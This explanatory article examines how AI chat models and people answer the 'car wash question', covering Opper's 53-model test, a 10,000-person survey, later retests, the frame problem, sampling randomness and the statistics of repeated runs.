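# How reliably AI chat assistants handle simple commonsense and goal-inference questions

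## The car wash question and the inference it requires

The car wash question tests everyday reasoning in AI chat assistants. It reads, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. A user named Kévin (@knowmadd) posted the question on the social network Mastodon on February 15, 2026, after trying it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four assistants recommended walking.

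The post spread quickly, drawing 1,499 points and 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). Much of the argument there was about whether language models can infer the prerequisites that people take for granted. Within days, the company Opper AI had put the car wash question to 53 models.

Kévin's four answers are weak evidence by themselves. Jo's account of them names the products but not the versions, settings or number of attempts. A *model* is the trained language model, and an *assistant* is the product a company builds on it, with its own instructions, settings and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. Kévin tested assistants, while Jo and several later researchers sent their questions directly to models. Jo's version of the question used 100 meters, but some retellings use 100 feet.

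### What the speaker leaves out

Written out in full, the reasoning is longer than the question.

| Step | Does the speaker state it? |
|---|---|
| The speaker wants a clean car. | Yes |
| The washing will happen at the car wash. | No, though mentioning the car wash suggests it |
| The car must therefore get to the car wash. | No |
| The car is now with the speaker and not at the car wash. | No, though the option of driving suggests it |
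| Walking moves only the speaker, and driving moves the speaker and the car. | No |
| The speaker should drive. | This is the answer |

The speaker also gives the distance, 50 meters, which plays no part in this chain. It affects how much time and effort the trip takes. For many trips that is all anyone needs to know, and walking is the sensible way to get a coffee 50 meters away. The distance is therefore a *cue*, a prominent stated detail that favors one answer. It conflicts with a *hidden constraint*, an unstated fact that the speaker must respect for the goal to be met. Here it is a *presence constraint*, meaning that some object has to be at the destination.

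*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the question in much the same way, as a case where an unstated constraint overrules a salient cue. Li, Zhang and colleagues consider it diagnostic because it is easy. Nobody needs specialist knowledge of cars or car washes to answer it, so a wrong answer is hard to put down to missing facts.

The car wash question is only partly a test of *goal inference*, though discussions often treat it as one. Goal inference means working out what a person wants to achieve from a question that does not spell it out. Here the speaker nearly spells out the goal in the first sentence. The listener mostly has to work out what the goal requires, and then give that requirement more weight than the distance.

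### Why people leave such things unsaid

Omissions like these are normal in conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice gave an influential account of how they work in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). According to *Paul Grice* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began by observing that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree. This led him to the Cooperative Principle, which holds that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He grouped more specific maxims under the headings Quantity, Quality, Relation and Manner. The two Quantity maxims are to be as informative as the exchange requires and to be no more informative than that. The only Relation maxim is to be relevant.

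In one of Grice's examples, a driver, A, says, "I am out of petrol," and B replies that there is a garage round the corner. B does not add that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, but A can work this out because B's remark would otherwise be irrelevant.

The car wash question can be analyzed the same way. The second sentence, which says where the car wash is, is relevant to someone who wants a clean car only if the car will be washed there. That inference is the second step in the table. The second maxim of Quantity explains what else the question leaves out. If the speaker added that the car was at home, that it could not move by itself and that the machinery at the car wash could not reach it from 50 meters away, the listener would learn nothing new. Most listeners would start to wonder why the speaker was mentioning these facts.

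Grice's account also supports an objection to the test. Cooperative speakers normally ask for information they lack, and a car owner presumably knows that a car wash needs a car. A listener who assumes the question is sincere might therefore look for an unusual situation in which it makes sense. Perhaps the car is already at the car wash, or the speaker means to buy soap there and wash the car at home. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* reports that some people on social media blamed the testers for writing prompts with too little information.

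The objection has some force, but it does not justify recommending walking without qualification. If the car were already at the car wash, the speaker could drive there only in a second car, which nobody has mentioned. The soap reading requires an errand that the wording does not suggest. A listener who took either possibility seriously would have reason to ask where the car is or to give an answer for each case. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, points out in the same article that people would find it maddening if an assistant always asked what they meant, yet they get annoyed when it jumps to conclusions. For an ordinary reader of the question, driving remains the answer that requires the fewest assumptions beyond what the speaker said.

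### The frame problem

Computer scientists faced the problem of unstated facts long before chat assistants existed. In the 1960s, some AI researchers wanted to build a program that would store its knowledge as sentences in formal logic and act once it could prove that a plan would reach its goal. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, tried this on an everyday task in which one person wants to talk to another by telephone. The plan is to look up the number in the phone book and then dial it. The premises include that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, and that the other person is at home.

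The proof failed because nothing in the premises guaranteed that the caller would still have the telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person would still be at home. McCarthy and Hayes could repair it only by adding assumptions about what stays the same, which they admitted were "quite ad hoc". With *n* actions and *m* changeable conditions, a programmer might have to write *mn* such assumptions. A modest world of 100 actions and 1,000 conditions could therefore need 100,000, nearly all too obvious for a person to think of. McCarthy and Hayes named this the frame problem.

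The car wash question contains a small instance of it. A program of this kind would need one statement that walking somewhere leaves one's car where it was, and another that driving brings the car along. Without the first, it could not rule out that the car is at the car wash when its owner arrives on foot.

*The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this narrow form of the problem "more-or-less solved". The solutions generally rest on a default rule that an action leaves a condition unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Ordinary logic cannot express a rule with open-ended exceptions, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so researchers developed logics in which new information can cancel an earlier inference.

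In the same paper, McCarthy and Hayes also pointed out that even a sound plan for making a telephone call can fail in many ways. The page may be missing from the phone book, the number may be out of date, the telephone system may be down, or the other person may suddenly fall ill. A programmer can add a condition to exclude each of these, but can always think of more. McCarthy and Hayes proposed a logical operator meaning "normally", but warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless. A trip to the car wash has the same open-ended list of conditions. The car needs a working battery, the driver needs the keys, and the car wash has to be open. A sensible adviser leaves nearly all of these conditions unmentioned but still notices that the car has to be at the car wash, which decides between walking and driving.

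Philosophers later widened the frame problem into a question about relevance. The encyclopedia entry illustrates it with a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now ready to fill. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now bare. Which consequences of an action are relevant depends on its purpose, and rules for what is relevant in each context seem to need further rules for recognizing the context. Similarly, the car's location is decisive for someone who wants the car washed but irrelevant to someone going to the car wash to collect a forgotten umbrella.

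Jo calls the car wash question a clean modern example of the frame problem. That description fits the wide version of the problem, which is how a system picks out, from everything it has information about, the one unstated fact that matters now. It fits the narrow version less well, which concerns the shortage of statements about what stays the same after an action. That shortage does not arise in its original form for a language model, because the model does not keep a database of logical sentences that somebody has to update after each action. The encyclopedia entry traces much of the problem's philosophical importance to the older picture of the mind as inference over sentences, although some authors argue that the problem also arises for neural networks, which include language models.

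### Tests of common sense

Language researchers turned this need into tests. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd schema challenge, which uses sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small," it refers to the suitcase. Grammar alone doesn't determine the answer, so a solver has to understand what it means for one thing to fit inside another. PIQA, which Yonatan Bisk and colleagues published in 2020, gives a practical goal and two proposed ways of reaching it, only one of which would work in the physical world. Language models came to score near human level on most tests of this sort, which is part of why the answers to Kévin's question surprised people. Li and colleagues place the car wash question in the same line of work,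 since it also requires the solver to supply something unstated. However, Winograd schemas are meant to exclude surface hints that would give away the answer, whereas the car wash question contains a strong hint that points to the wrong answer.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

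*Temperature* is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. If *z* is a token's score and *T* is the temperature, the probability of token *i* is

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens *j* in the vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has reached the point of recommending something, that "walk" has a score of 5 and "drive" a score of 3, and that every other token is negligible. At a temperature of 1 the model picks "walk" about 88% of the time. At 0.7, the value that Jo used, the figure rises to about 95%, and as the temperature approaches zero the choice becomes "walk" every time. Jo avoided zero for this reason, since answers that never vary would have hidden any partial effect of changing the prompt. Researchers often express such a preference as *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In the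 example the log-odds at a temperature of 1 are 2 in favor of walking, and a value of zero would mean that both answers were equally likely.

The model computes each new token from all the text before it, so the order of a reply matters. If the reply opens with "Walk," it most naturally continues with reasons for walking. If it first states that the car has to get to the car wash, the model computes its recommendation from text that includes that fact. Jo stresses that this describes how tokens follow one another, not psychology.

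Two features of modern assistants rely on this dependence on earlier text. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Companies use it to set an assistant's tone and rules, and users normally do not see it. A *thinking mode* makes the model write out reasoning before its answer, so the answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the question. ChatGPT, for example, has offered a choice between an "instant" setting and one that takes longer. Two people who type the same question into the same assistant may therefore be using quite different system prompts or thinking settings. In one of their tests, Li and colleagues left the system prompt empty and kept each model's default reasoning settings.

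Finally, a tester must decide how to score the reply. Free-form advice is hard to score by machine. Jo's first scoring program searched each reply for the words "walk" and "drive", and it marked every reply that discussed both options as ambiguous, whatever the reply recommended. One way to avoid this problem is a *forced choice*, in which the model must pick one of two given answers. Li and colleagues had models begin their replies with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B", and they varied which option came first so that a habit of picking A would not distort the results. For models whose internal probabilities they could inspect, they compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly instead of sampling a reply. The format makes scoring nearly automatic, but, as they acknowledge, it limits what a model can do. In ordinary use, an assistant could ask where the car is, or recommend walking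 over first to check the queue and then fetching the car, but a forced choice allows neither reply.

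## How models and people answered the question

### Opper's test of 53 models

The screenshots that followed Kévin's post were hard to compare because each came from one person's account, with that person's settings. In February 2026, Felix Wunderlich and José Sabater of Opper AI, which sells access to many developers' models through a single gateway, put the original 50-meter question to 53 models under the same conditions (Wunderlich, 2026, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). They used default settings and no system prompt, and required each model to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning in a separate field. On one call to each model, 11 chose driving and 42 chose walking.

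| Developer | Models tested | Chose driving | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Google | 8 | 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro |
| xAI | 4 | 2 | Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Reasoning |
| Moonshot | 4 | 1 | Kimi K2.5 |
| Meta | 4 | 0 | |
| Perplexity | 3 | 2 | Sonar, Sonar Pro |
| Zhipu | 3 | 1 | GLM-5 |
| Mistral | 3 | 0 | |
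| DeepSeek | 2 | 0 | |
| MiniMax | 1 | 0 | |

Newer and larger models did not always do better. GPT-5 correctly chose driving, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 chose walking. The older, smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite answered correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said that the models failing the question were typically the smaller ones or those with thinking switched off. Opper's results include exceptions to his claim about size. They do not show whether he is right about thinking, because the models' default settings differ in how much reasoning they allow before an answer. GPT-5.2 may have done worse than GPT-5 only because of this difference in settings.

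The reasoning field could help a model choose only if the model filled it in before answering, and Wunderlich does not say which field came first.

The total of 42 out of 53 also depends on which models Opper chose to list. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears a second time as "Gemini 2.5 Pro EU", and Kimi K2 Thinking and its Turbo version have separate entries. Closely related models are likely to make the same mistake, so the 42 wrong answers amount to fewer than 42 independent pieces of evidence. A single call is also weak evidence about any one model. Of the 11 models that chose driving on the first call, only five did so on all ten further calls.

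The total also does not show how often people who asked a chat assistant received bad advice, because Opper called the models without an assistant's instructions, memory or web search. Wunderlich, in *About the AI Roundtable*, distrusts the early screenshots because users' memories and settings might have affected them. Testing the 53 models without these features made them easier to compare, but it also made the test less like ordinary use.

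Opper has a commercial interest in the lesson readers draw, because it sells tools for "context engineering", which means giving a model relevant examples and background with each request. Wunderlich recommends this method to businesses and argues that picking the right model is not enough. As evidence, Wunderlich cites a different experiment, in which a small model with curated examples matched a leading model on an agent-building task at 98.6% lower cost, but does not report trying the method on the car wash question. Readers can check the counts because Opper published the data from every run.

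### What 10,000 people answered

Many people responded to the failures by saying humans would get the question wrong too. To test this, Opper asked Rapidata, a company that collects quick judgments from large groups, to put the same question to 10,000 people. They had the same two options and no further context, and 71.5% chose driving.

Wunderlich had expected a much higher figure. The write-up opens with the claim that any human instinctively knows the answer, but Rapidata's result contradicts this.

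With 10,000 respondents, the margin of sampling error is below one percentage point, but who the respondents were and how carefully they read matter more. Rapidata places very short surveys in mobile apps, including games, where users can answer one instead of watching an advertisement. Several online commenters doubted that the respondents cared about the answer or read the question properly, and Wunderlich describes them as having two buttons and no time to think. Rapidata says that it screens users for spam, but this does not make them read closely, and they had little to gain from answering correctly.

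Random clicking could explain all of the wrong answers, 28.5% of the total, only if 57% of respondents did it. This assumes that everyone else chose driving and that half of the random clicks landed on "drive". Skimming seems more likely, because someone who takes in only "50 meters" and "walk or drive" will lean toward walking. The survey can't confirm this, since respondents didn't explain their choices.

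Some readers noticed that 71.5% is close to GPT-5's score of 7 out of 10 and suspected that respondents had pasted the question into ChatGPT. Few people would probably do that for a survey in the middle of a game. GPT-5's score also comes from only ten calls, which is too few for the match to mean much.

Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but the ten-call results in the same article show that they did better than 46. Five models were right every time and two were right eight times out of ten, so seven beat the human rate of 71.5%. Subtracting only the five models with perfect scores gives 48. GPT-5 falls just below the human rate, though ten calls are too few to distinguish a true rate of 70% from one of 71.5%.

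Wunderlich also concludes that GPT-5 answered about as reliably as the average human, but the survey cannot support that comparison because each person answered only once. The result would be 71.5% for driving whether that share of people would always choose driving and the rest would always choose walking, or every person had a 71.5% chance of choosing driving on any occasion. GPT-5's score comes from repeated calls to one model, which changed its answer between calls, and nobody tested whether individual people do that.

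People can miss an obvious problem in a question even when they have the knowledge to spot it. In *From Words to Meaning*, Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's and had been warned that some questions might have something wrong with them. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It depends on the false name fitting the theme of the question, so it would not work with a name like Richard Nixon.

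The car wash question is only loosely similar to the Moses question, because it contains no false statement. In both cases, however, an answer that suits the general topic comes to mind before the reader has checked an important detail. It is therefore plausible that most of the 28.5% who answered wrongly knew that a car wash needs a car. Similarly, one wrong answer may not mean that a model lacks that information. But most people get the Moses question wrong, whereas fewer than three in ten of Rapidata's respondents and nearly eight in ten of Opper's models got the car wash question wrong.

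### Later tests, from March to July 2026

In *The Carwash Test* (2026), Christopher Horrocks, a writer who works at the University of Pennsylvania, tested chat products instead of bare models. Horrocks used a variant that opens with "My car is dirty," puts the car wash 100 feet (about 30 meters) away and asks whether to walk or drive. The shorter distance makes the cue for walking somewhat stronger than in the original. The speaker also no longer mentions wanting to wash the car, so an assistant has to infer the goal as well as what it requires.

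Horrocks reports entering the question once in a new chat on each attempt and counting the first reply. On March 22, 2026, Horrocks tried 20 configurations of nine systems, where a configuration is a product with a particular model and thinking setting. Twelve of the 20 replies recommended driving, but Horrocks gave full marks to only six of those, judging the others correct but too wordy. Claude Opus 4.6 passed with and without extended thinking, and Gemini 3 answered correctly in all three tiers. ChatGPT failed with both GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and Meta AI failed with Llama 4 in both fast and thinking modes.

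A second batch on May 3 included 51 runs and several new systems. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) reports 30 correct replies and 21 failures. Its subtitle says that most models still fail the test, which is true only if correct but wordy replies count as failures. The share of correct replies was 60% in March and 59% in May, but the two batches covered different products, so the similarity does not show that models stayed the same.

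Some developers' results improved, while others' worsened. Mistral 3 was right in two of its three modes in March, but its replacement, Mistral Medium 3.5, was right in none of three in May. DeepSeek R1 with thinking on was wrong on April 27 and right on May 3, and Horrocks believes it was updated in between. Systems new to the test, from Alibaba, Moonshot and the Swiss company Proton, failed seven of ten runs.

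Horrocks's May results also show why counting models can mislead. With thinking off, ChatGPT's options for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all recommended walking in exactly the same words. Horrocks infers that the four names led to one source of answers, which would mean that four of the 21 failures should be counted as one.

The product around a model also made a difference. GPT-5.2 with thinking off recommended walking in ChatGPT but driving in Microsoft Copilot, which runs models from other companies inside Microsoft's own product. Horrocks had told Copilot to ignore outside material and use only its own reasoning, so the product was not the only difference between the two tests. DeepSeek V3.2 chose walking in Opper's February test of bare models but recommended driving in DeepSeek's chat product on March 28, both with thinking on and with it off.

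Opper built AI Roundtable, a public site where visitors choose a question and a set of models. According to Wunderlich, each model first answers alone, with no system prompt. The largest car wash session, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, polled 35 models. Opper ran it between the release of Grok 4.3 on April 30 and the middle of June 2026. In free-form answers, 22 models recommended walking and 12 driving, which leaves one unaccounted for.

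Twelve of the 34 answers were correct, a higher share than in February, but many of the models were new. Most models that appeared in both tests gave the same answer as on their single call in February. The two exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro, which switched from walking to driving, and Grok 4, which recommended walking after choosing driving on all ten of its repeated calls in February. The later poll had no forced choice, which may have affected the result.

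Answers varied across smaller sessions on the same site, so a single answer proves little. In a four-model session published by May 28, only GPT-5.5 chose walking. In another, published by May 29, only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did. All seven models in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, published by July 1, chose driving. The table compares seven models' answers across these sessions and the 35-model poll.

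| Model | Four models, by May 28 | Four models, by May 29 | 35 models, by mid-June | Seven models, by July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Walk | Walk | Drive | Drive |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Drive | Walk | Drive | Drive |
| Grok 4.3 | Drive | Drive | Walk | Drive |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Drive | – | Walk | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | – | Walk | Drive |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | Drive | – | Drive |
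| Kimi K2.6 | – | – | Drive | Drive |

Five of the seven models gave both answers. The other two always chose driving, but each appears only twice, and one of them, Kimi K2.6, had failed in both of its modes in Horrocks's May test with the 100-foot wording. The sessions differed slightly in wording and format, so not every change in the table is due to chance. Each date shows when a session was already public, so the dates may not match the order in which Opper's visitors ran the sessions.

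Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, published by July 30, 2026, includes the newest models in any of these tests. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 each answered a reworded question once, and all chose driving. The result is encouraging but does not establish that any of them is reliable, because four models that were each right only 70% of the time would all be right together in about a quarter of such sessions. Jo also mentions a repository by Ryan Allen for measuring the failure across models. None of these tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in December 2026.

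### Whether models have learned the answer

Models released since February may do better because developers trained them on text that discusses the question. Marina Danilevsky, the IBM researcher, told IBM that because the example is on Reddit, "it's been learned", and that people who try it at home will no longer get the wrong answer.

The May and June results show that this claim was too strong. Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 both came out after the question had spread, yet both recommended walking in Opper's 35-model poll. Danilevsky's own account of training helps explain why. A model can learn from a new post only if its developer trains it further, and a single correction then competes with many millions of other pieces of data. Much of what people posted about the car wash question also showed models recommending walking, so a model trained on the discussion would not necessarily learn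 the right answer.

It is hard to tell from a reply whether a model has seen the question before, because a model can evidently notice that a question resembles a riddle without having seen that particular one. Claude Fable 5 may have recognized the question when it called it a classic trick question in July, but Claude Opus 4.6 used similar language in the Opper poll. Opus 4.6 had already answered correctly in February, only days after the question spread and too soon for Anthropic to have trained it on the discussion.

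Noticing the resemblance does not guarantee a correct answer either. Horrocks reports that in April DeepSeek R1 wrote out the right answer in its reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and recommended walking. Horrocks deletes each test chat to reduce the risk of the test influencing later results, but says an outsider cannot know whether earlier exposure contributed to Claude's good results in May.

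The effect of web search is easier to see. A model that can look up discussions of the question can answer it without working out that the car has to come along. On March 28, Perplexity's assistant recommended driving and cited Reddit. In the 35-model poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave the right answer and described the question as a known benchmark called the "car wash test". In February the same model had justified driving with calculations about the energy needed to produce a walker's food.

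Correct answers to the original question were therefore weaker evidence of good reasoning in July than in February. Wrong answers are still useful evidence of poor reasoning, since exposure to the discussion should generally have made the question easier.

### Whether the question is fair

Nearly three in ten people chose walking, which gave new support to the complaint that the question is ambiguous. Walking may be the right answer on some reasonable reading, such as that the car is already at the car wash or that the speaker wants to go over and pay first.

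Models that read the question in such a way would be expected to say so, and in these tests they had room to do so. Wunderlich found that the wrong answers in February all argued in much the same way that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking is more efficient, saves fuel and is better for the environment. One of Claude Opus 4.5's replies fits the ambiguity explanation better. It suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which would make sense if the car were already there.

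The free-form answers in the later poll followed a similar pattern. Of the 22 models that recommended walking, only Claude Opus 4.7 supported the advice by naming a different errand, such as buying supplies. Many of the others listed reasons to drive instead, including bad weather, heavy items to carry and difficulty walking, but most of these lists left out the fact that the car has to be washed. A model's stated reasons may not reveal what produced its answer, but nothing in these replies suggests that an unusual reading of the question was a common cause of the mistake.

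Walking is not a complete answer even if the speaker could pay first, because they would still have to come back for the car. A good reply can cover that case. In the same poll, GPT-5 recommended driving and added that the user could walk over first to check the queue. In March, Horrocks recorded a similar answer from Perplexity's assistant, which recommended driving but added that the user should walk if the question was about getting from a parking spot to the entrance.

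Others object that the question sounds like a trick, which puts an assistant that takes users at their word at a disadvantage. *The Car Wash Test*, a newsletter essay, replies that under Grice's maxims, a listener should assume ordinary circumstances unless the speaker mentions others. Here, the listener should assume that the speaker has a drivable car with them and wants it washed at the nearby car wash. Taking the speaker at their word therefore leads to driving. A reader who suspects a trick should reach the same answer, because they would look for whatever makes the obvious answer wrong.

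The complaint applies more strongly to the scoring. Opper's forced-choice format gave respondents no way to ask where the car was. In one of the 21 failures Horrocks recorded in May, Mistral Medium 3.5 asked four clarifying questions and made no recommendation. It is harsh to count that reply the same as advice to leave the car at home, but reclassifying it would still leave 20 failures in 51 runs.

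## Why one model gives different answers on repeated runs

### Opper's ten-run retest

In February 2026, after calling each of the 53 models once, Opper called each one ten more times, for 530 additional calls. Each of these was a *run*, an independent answer to the prompt in a fresh conversation. Wunderlich reports that Opper used no cache or memory that could have carried an answer from one run to the next.

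| Correct runs out of ten | Models | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok 4.1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 6 | 1 | GLM-4.7 |
| 5 | 1 | Kimi K2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 Flash, Sonar Pro |
| 2 | 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro EU, Kimi K2 Thinking, MiniMax M2.1 |
| 1 | 4 | DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo |
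| 0 | 33 | All Llama and Mistral models, all Claude models except Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Sonar and others |

The first call was misleading for several models. Sonar correctly chose driving on its first call, then chose walking on all ten later calls. According to Wunderlich, it made the same argument every time, about the energy needed to produce a walker's food, even though its conclusion changed. GLM-4.7 failed on its first call, then answered correctly on six of the next ten.

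The single call was still an accurate estimate for the whole group. In that call, 11 of 53 answers were correct (21%), compared with 106 of 530 (20%) in the retest. Lucky and unlucky answers roughly cancel out across many models, but a single answer from one model can still be right or wrong by luck.

The average also does not show how much the models differed. If every model had had a 20% chance of being right on each run, about six of the 53 would have scored 0/10 and almost certainly none would have scored 10/10. Instead, 38 models scored either 0/10 or 10/10. Most models therefore leaned strongly toward one answer, usually the wrong one, and all the disagreement between runs came from the other 15.

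### Each run is a new draw

Because a model draws its reply token by token, the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(reply) = p(first token | question) × p(second token | question, first token) × …

The model's chance of being right, *p*, is the total probability of all replies that recommend driving. Right and wrong replies can already differ in their first words. In the examples Wunderlich quotes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correct reply opens with the user's wish to wash the car, and the wrong one opens with how short 50 meters is.

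If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% when *p* is 0.5, 18% when *p* is 0.9 and about 2% when *p* is 0.99. The model's answer therefore seems to change often when *p* is near 0.5 and seems fixed when *p* is near 0 or 1.

Li and colleagues measured this preference directly in seven models. They added "Final:" to the end of a version of the question that gave the distance as 100 meters, then compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. If *s* is the log-odds in favor of "walk", the chance of "drive" is 1/(1 + e^*s*), ignoring all other words. Averaged over six phrasings, *s* was 13.8 for Qwen3-4B, which corresponds to about one "drive" in a million draws. For Qwen3.5-27B, *s* was 2.2, which corresponds to about one in ten. The wrong answer, "walk", is more likely in both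 models, but ten draws from the second would include at least one "drive" about 65% of the time.

These probabilities also depend on how the model is tested. GPT-OSS-120B had log-odds of −2.4, which implies a 92% chance of "drive", but it was right in only one of ten runs in Opper's test. Opper used a shorter distance and asked for written reasoning as well as a choice, and either difference could have changed the result. Opper also used each provider's default settings, so the models in the table may have run at different temperatures.

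### What ten runs can and cannot establish

If the runs are independent, a model that is right with probability *p* passes all *k* runs with probability *p*^*k*. A model that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of scoring 10/10, and one that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance.

A perfect score in ten runs is weak evidence that a model is reliable. By the same formula, a model with a true success rate of 74% would score 10/10 about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so by the usual 95% standard a perfect score rules out only rates below 74%. Wunderlich calls the five models with perfect scores the only reliable ones, but ten runs are too few to establish that. Grok 4, one of the five, recommended walking in Opper's later 35-model poll.

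By the same calculation, a model that scored 0/10 could have a true rate as high as 26%, so the scores do not establish Wunderlich's claim that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models in that group. One reply suggests otherwise, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose walking.

Scores in the middle are even less precise. GPT-5's 7/10 is compatible with any true rate from about 35% to 93%, according to the Clopper–Pearson method, which works from the exact probabilities of each possible score. The more familiar formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

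*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*),

where *p̂* is the observed share of correct runs and *n* is the number of runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it fails on small samples. For 10/10 or 0/10 it gives a margin of error of zero, as though ten runs had settled the matter. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves better with few runs. The Wilson interval for 7/10 runs from 40% to 89%, somewhat narrower than the exact one. With either method, ten runs cannot show that GPT-5 is worse than GLM-5, which scored 8/10.

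Claiming a high success rate requires many more runs. If none fail, the number of runs needed to claim a success rate of at least *p* with 95% confidence is the smallest *n* for which *p*^*n* is at most 0.05.

| Claim | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least 90% of the time | 29 | 46 |
| Right at least 95% of the time | 59 | 93 |
| Right at least 99% of the time | 299 | 473 |

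Testing all 53 models for 99% reliability would take at least 15,847 calls, or 299 per model, instead of 530. Good models would sometimes fail, since a model that is right 99.9% of the time gives at least one wrong answer in about a quarter of 299-call tests.

### Accuracy and consistency across many questions

Across a set of questions, *accuracy* is the share of all runs that are correct, and *consistency* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on every run. Researchers who study agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps) call consistency pass^k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) credits this measure to Yao and colleagues (2024). A similar-looking measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* runs succeeds. For a single question that a model gets right half the time, pass@10 is 99.9% and pass^10 is 0.1%.

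The choice of measure matters. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when all three runs had to succeed instead of at least one.

Li and colleagues found a smaller gap between accuracy and consistency when they asked 14 models 142 everyday questions with hidden constraints, ten times each. Average accuracy was 84.2%, and the models answered 69.3% of the questions correctly on all ten runs. If every model had had the same 84.2% chance of answering each question correctly on each run, the second figure would have been only about 18%. The models were therefore consistent on most questions, and their errors were concentrated on the rest. BrainBench, a set of 100 brainteasers, also shows a gap between accuracy and consistency.

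The two measures can rank models differently. Kimi K2.5 was more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro on these questions (93.5% against 90.9%) but less consistent (81.7% against 84.5%). Li and colleagues prefer accuracy as their main measure because the all-ten score mixes how well a model reasons with how much its sampling varies. Accuracy is also more relevant to someone who will ask a question only once, while a business that sends the same kind of request thousands of times has more reason to care about consistency.

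A model's runs can agree with one another and all be wrong, as *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, points out. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score agreement on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 when a model succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. On Opper's results, GPT-5 would score 0.16, while each of the 33 models that never answered correctly would score 1.

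Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two sets of agent tasks. Agreement between runs remained low for every model, despite two years of gains in accuracy. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on this measure, possibly because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. The tasks involved web searches, files and customer databases, so the results may not apply to one-line questions, but they are a reason not to assume that a more capable model will be more consistent.

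### Variation at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different replies even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score and should therefore give the same reply each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

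The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. On a computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so a user's reply can depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 replies were identical. The change also slowed the model. In a separate speed test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

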